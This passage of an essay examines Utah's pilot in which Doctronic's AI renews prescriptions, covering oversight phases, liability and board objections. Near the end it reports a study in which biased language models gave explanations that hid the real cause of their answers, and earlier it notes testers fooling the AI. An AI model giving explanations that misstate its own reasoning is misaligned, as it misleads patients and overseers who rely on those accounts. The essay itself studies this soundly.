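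If Doctronic's AI renewed the blood-pressure tablets of the woman with the headache and they harmed her, several organizations would be partly responsible, but perhaps no person would have made the decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out who does what. Officials and the company signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The service opened in January 2026.

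The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It first confirms the patient's identity, checks a photograph of the label or bottle, and looks up the prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and new symptoms. If anything looks complicated or contradictory, it must pass the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any time.

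Physicians' checks become less frequent in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one after it has gone.
- After that, physicians review a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

The agreement sets the first stage at 250 patients, but Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) and other reports describe it as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would make it much longer. The Medical Economics article also reports that the program excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests, but the list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose effect physicians normally check with blood tests.

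Even 250 patients in each class would reveal little about rare harms. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05). If they found none among 1,250 patients, the rate could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000.

### Who answers for the renewals

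The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and it leaves patients free to sue the company. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state offices that arise from its work. Company officials told Medical Economics that their malpractice policy explicitly covers the AI and is meant to hold it to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. This coverage helps an injured patient because a start-up may not have the money to pay her itself. But the agreement requires only that Doctronic have adequate financial resources and sets no minimum for the insurance, so what she could collect depends on the policy's limits and exclusions.

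The agreement also provides for a "named prescriber", a clinician whose name appears on the renewal. The state will not discipline her for lending her name if she does nothing else and has no direct contact with the patient. This protects her license from the moral crumple zone, which is fair because she didn't make the decision. But it also means the prescription carries the name of someone who may know nothing about the patient. The state also excused the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision for review, and privacy law may still entitle the patient to see her data, but the waiver makes it harder for her to find out what went wrong.

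The state's medical licensing board learned of the program only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, points out in KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the program's drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Speaking for himself, he also asked who would be liable for a harmful refill, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026).

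State officials refused to suspend the program. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), explains that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was still the case in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Physician approval answers the concern about the program's current operation, but not the objection to its later phases.

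Early results are reassuring but limited. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most a minor to moderate risk. Outside testers found ways to deliberately fool the AI, but the state thinks typical users are unlikely to come to harm. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

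Most of these data come from Doctronic. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a June letter that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not show that the AI is safe, and asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before the AI acts alone. The college is right, because the reviewers see what the AI collected and may miss anything it failed to ask about. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The slides also include an independent evaluation, stricter requirements on health records and new terms to clarify liability. The state has removed at least one drug from the list, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, but accounts differ on how many others it removed.

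Utah has made later pilots stricter in some ways. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs, needs physicians to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% agreement on recommended renewals would fail that test if the state counted agreement the same way. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health, whose AI has prescribed acne creams since October, met the licensing board before it started, and that the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. Nolla's prescriptions still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that Nolla's agreement and two others from the same month do not shield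 anyone from lawsuits.

### Whether only a human can answer

John Whyte of the AMA objected to the Utah program in Fortune (2026), saying that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". Accountability covers several things that an injured patient may want, and a company can provide some of them. For *Why do people sue doctors?* (1994), Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips surveyed 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action. The respondents wanted to prevent similar accidents, to get an explanation, to receive compensation, and to have staff or the organization held to account.

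A company can pay compensation at least as well as a physician can, but accurate AI will still harm people without being defective. The eye-screening software misses about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease. One of those 13 may have no claim if nobody was negligent and the software worked as advertised. She might have no claim against a careful physician who missed the disease either. New Zealand avoids much of this problem by compensating many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. A government could finance a similar fund for AI with a charge on each decision, and the fund could compensate patients even if no physician had signed off on the decision.

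A company may also be better than a physician at preventing the next accident. Inspectors can replay the AI's logs, and one correction reaches every patient who uses the software. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time, which would stop the service throughout the state, whereas suspending one physician doesn't prevent her colleagues from repeating her mistake. But because all these patients use the same software, an error can reach thousands of them before anyone notices it. Inspection also works only if regulators have the staff and independence to do it.

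A physician's clearest advantage over an AI is in explanation. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues held focus groups with 52 patients for *Patients' and Physicians' Attitudes Regarding the Disclosure of Medical Errors* (2003). Patients wanted an apology, and they wanted to know what had happened, why, and how the hospital would prevent it from happening again. An AI can answer these questions fluently, but its answers may not describe how it reached its decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased LLMs toward certain answers, for example by making "A" the right choice in every sample question. The LLMs often gave the biased answer and justified it without mentioning the pattern. People also misreport their own reasons, so a physician's explanation can be sincere and still wrong. But a physician can be sorry for what she did, and the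 patient can judge whether she means her apology.

An institution can do much of this too. The University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate errors, admit them to patients and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state, but it still suggests that many patients accept an answer from a hospital, at least when people from the hospital deliver it. None of these studies involved AI, so they can't show whether patients would accept the same answer from a software company.

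If the endocrinologist overrides the warning and the nodule is cancer, she can tell the patient what she saw on the scan and why she thought a biopsy would do more harm than good. This is what Parsons and Rodman mean by owning a decision. A physician who approved the AI's answer in 12 seconds can't explain the decision this way. She could apologize for not having looked, but the patient might reasonably ask why the hospital had given the physician 300 cases to approve in an hour.
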